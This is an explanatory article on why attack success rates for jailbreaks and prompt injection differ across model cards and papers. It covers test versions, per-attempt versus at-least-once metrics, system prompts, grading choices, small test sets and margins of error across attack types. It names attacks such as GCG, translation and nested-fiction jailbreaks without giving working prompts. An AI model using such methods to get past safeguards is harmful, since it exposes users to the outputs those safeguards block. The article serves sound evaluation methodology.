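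The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to build safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to evaluate how someone could get around them. It also calls for open-ended testing and, in many cases, independent evaluators. It does not call for developers to keep any attack type out of training. A company could therefore satisfy these parts of the code using only attacks it had prepared for, provided the testing was otherwise thorough.

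### Why success rates from different reports don't compare

Even two figures for the same model on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 2.0% of Gray Swan's injections succeeded against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The figure rose because the evaluation changed, not because the model became weaker. According to the card, the newer results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and are the first to count cases where a detector passes the request to an older model.

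On the same version of the test, the attack success rate fell by almost four-fifths from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the earlier figure for Opus 5, which came from a different version, would suggest that the rate had only halved. Here the mismatch understates the improvement, but it could as easily have overstated it.

About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, and 23% of all its runs, were passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which raises a question about what the test measured. Anthropic argues that this made no difference, because 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded against the older model and 4 of 5,471 succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. So few successes are weak evidence for that claim. If every run were independent, one success in 1,653 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.34%, roughly five times the rate observed for Fable 5.1.

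Reports also differ in what they divide by. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in the browser is a share of all the attacks that the model encountered, and its attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The Gray Swan figures are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of the 100 browser attempts had an independent 1.4% chance of success. The attacker would then succeed at least once in

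1 − (1 − 0.014)^100

of the environments, or about 76%. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the environments that are easiest to attack. But 1.4% and 76% could describe the same test.

Small changes in the setup can change a result by as much as a new defence would. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack, GCG, on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in several ways that a competent researcher might choose. They varied the hidden formatting around the prompt, which characters the attack could use, and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. In another experiment, on Llama 2, mishandling a single space reduced the success rate by 28%. This mistake is easy to miss because the space doesn't appear in the model's output text.

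System prompts affect results for commercial models too, and can reverse a ranking. Anthropic sent harmful requests, with no attack applied, to several models, once without a system prompt and once with the one its Claude app uses. The table shows the percentage of responses it judged harmful.

| Model | No system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 |
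| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 |

Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four without a system prompt and almost the best in the app. A company building its own product on Fable 5.1 would write its own system prompt, so neither result would apply exactly. Anthropic grades these responses strictly. It attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to answers about illegal drugs, many of which discouraged use but included practical detail.

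Reported success rates also depend on how answers are graded. Nguyen and colleagues graded eight attacks on three models with three methods. The average success rate was 68.3% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 26.8% according to a language model with written criteria, and 20.0% according to a classifier trained on human preferences. No single correction would convert the language model's results into the classifier's, because neither was consistently stricter. The translation attack had a success rate of 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model, while an attack using nested fiction had rates of 0% and 37.3% respectively.

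Nguyen and colleagues also point out that choosing the best of many responses multiplies a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers at random, and the tester counts an attack as successful when any of 15 answers to a request is flagged, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have an attack success rate of about 54%.

Finally, many test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues find that commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a test of that size could easily miss a defence that lowered the rate from 55% to 45%. Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed OpenAI's results for deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules, and found that some key comparisons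 would be inconclusive on the public test sets alone. They acknowledge that larger tests take a lot of computation. GCG, for example, runs the model 256,000 times at its usual settings to produce one attack prompt. But they still call for larger test sets, and for papers to give margins of error, which few did at the time.

### Margins of error for attack types

The margins of error that developers report usually cover variation between prompts. Anthropic's margin of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 on plain harmful requests estimates how much the result might change with other requests of the same sort. To predict how a model will handle a new type of attack, a tester needs to know how much results vary between types of attack, and that margin is usually far wider.

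Suppose a developer withholds eight attack types, tests 100 prompts of each, and finds attack success rates of 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 60%. The average is 12.5%. If the developer treated the 800 prompts as one sample, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and the result would look precise. But the question is about types, and there are only eight. The standard deviation of the eight rates is 20.3 points, so the standard error of their average is

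20.3 / √8 ≈ 7.2 points

which is six times as large. The usual 95% interval for eight observations would run from about −4% to 29%. A negative success rate is impossible, and the formula gives one because it assumes that the rates are spread fairly evenly around their average. Here one type is responsible for most of the spread. If the developer had happened to choose another type with a rate of 0% in place of the one with 60%, the average would have been 5%.

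As with the image tests, the average may be the wrong figure to report, because an attacker who tries several types of attack will soon find the one that works 60% of the time. If a card gave only the average, readers would not see that rate, which is the most useful number in the test. Listing all eight rates would let them choose which to use.

Now suppose that another developer withholds twelve types and none of them succeeds. If a share q of all possible types would succeed, the chance that twelve types drawn at random would all fail is (1 − q)^12. This falls to 5% when

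q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of types would succeed. To bring the limit down to 5%, the developer would need 59 types without a single success, which is more than most benchmarks contain. The same formula applies to The Decoder's headline about Opus 5, which rests on a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet, the limit would be 2.3%, and that is for new scenarios, not for new types of attack.

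The 22% also holds only if the developer drew the twelve types at random from all the types the model will ever face. Known types are not a random sample of those, so the true share could be well above 22% even if the test has no errors.

Developers can also inflate the count of types, perhaps unintentionally, because there is no agreed rule for where one attack type ends and the next begins. A developer who divided each of the twelve types into three variants could report 36 types with no successful attacks, and the formula would give a limit of 8%. But variants of one type tend to succeed or fail together, so the developer would have learned very little more about attacks of other kinds.
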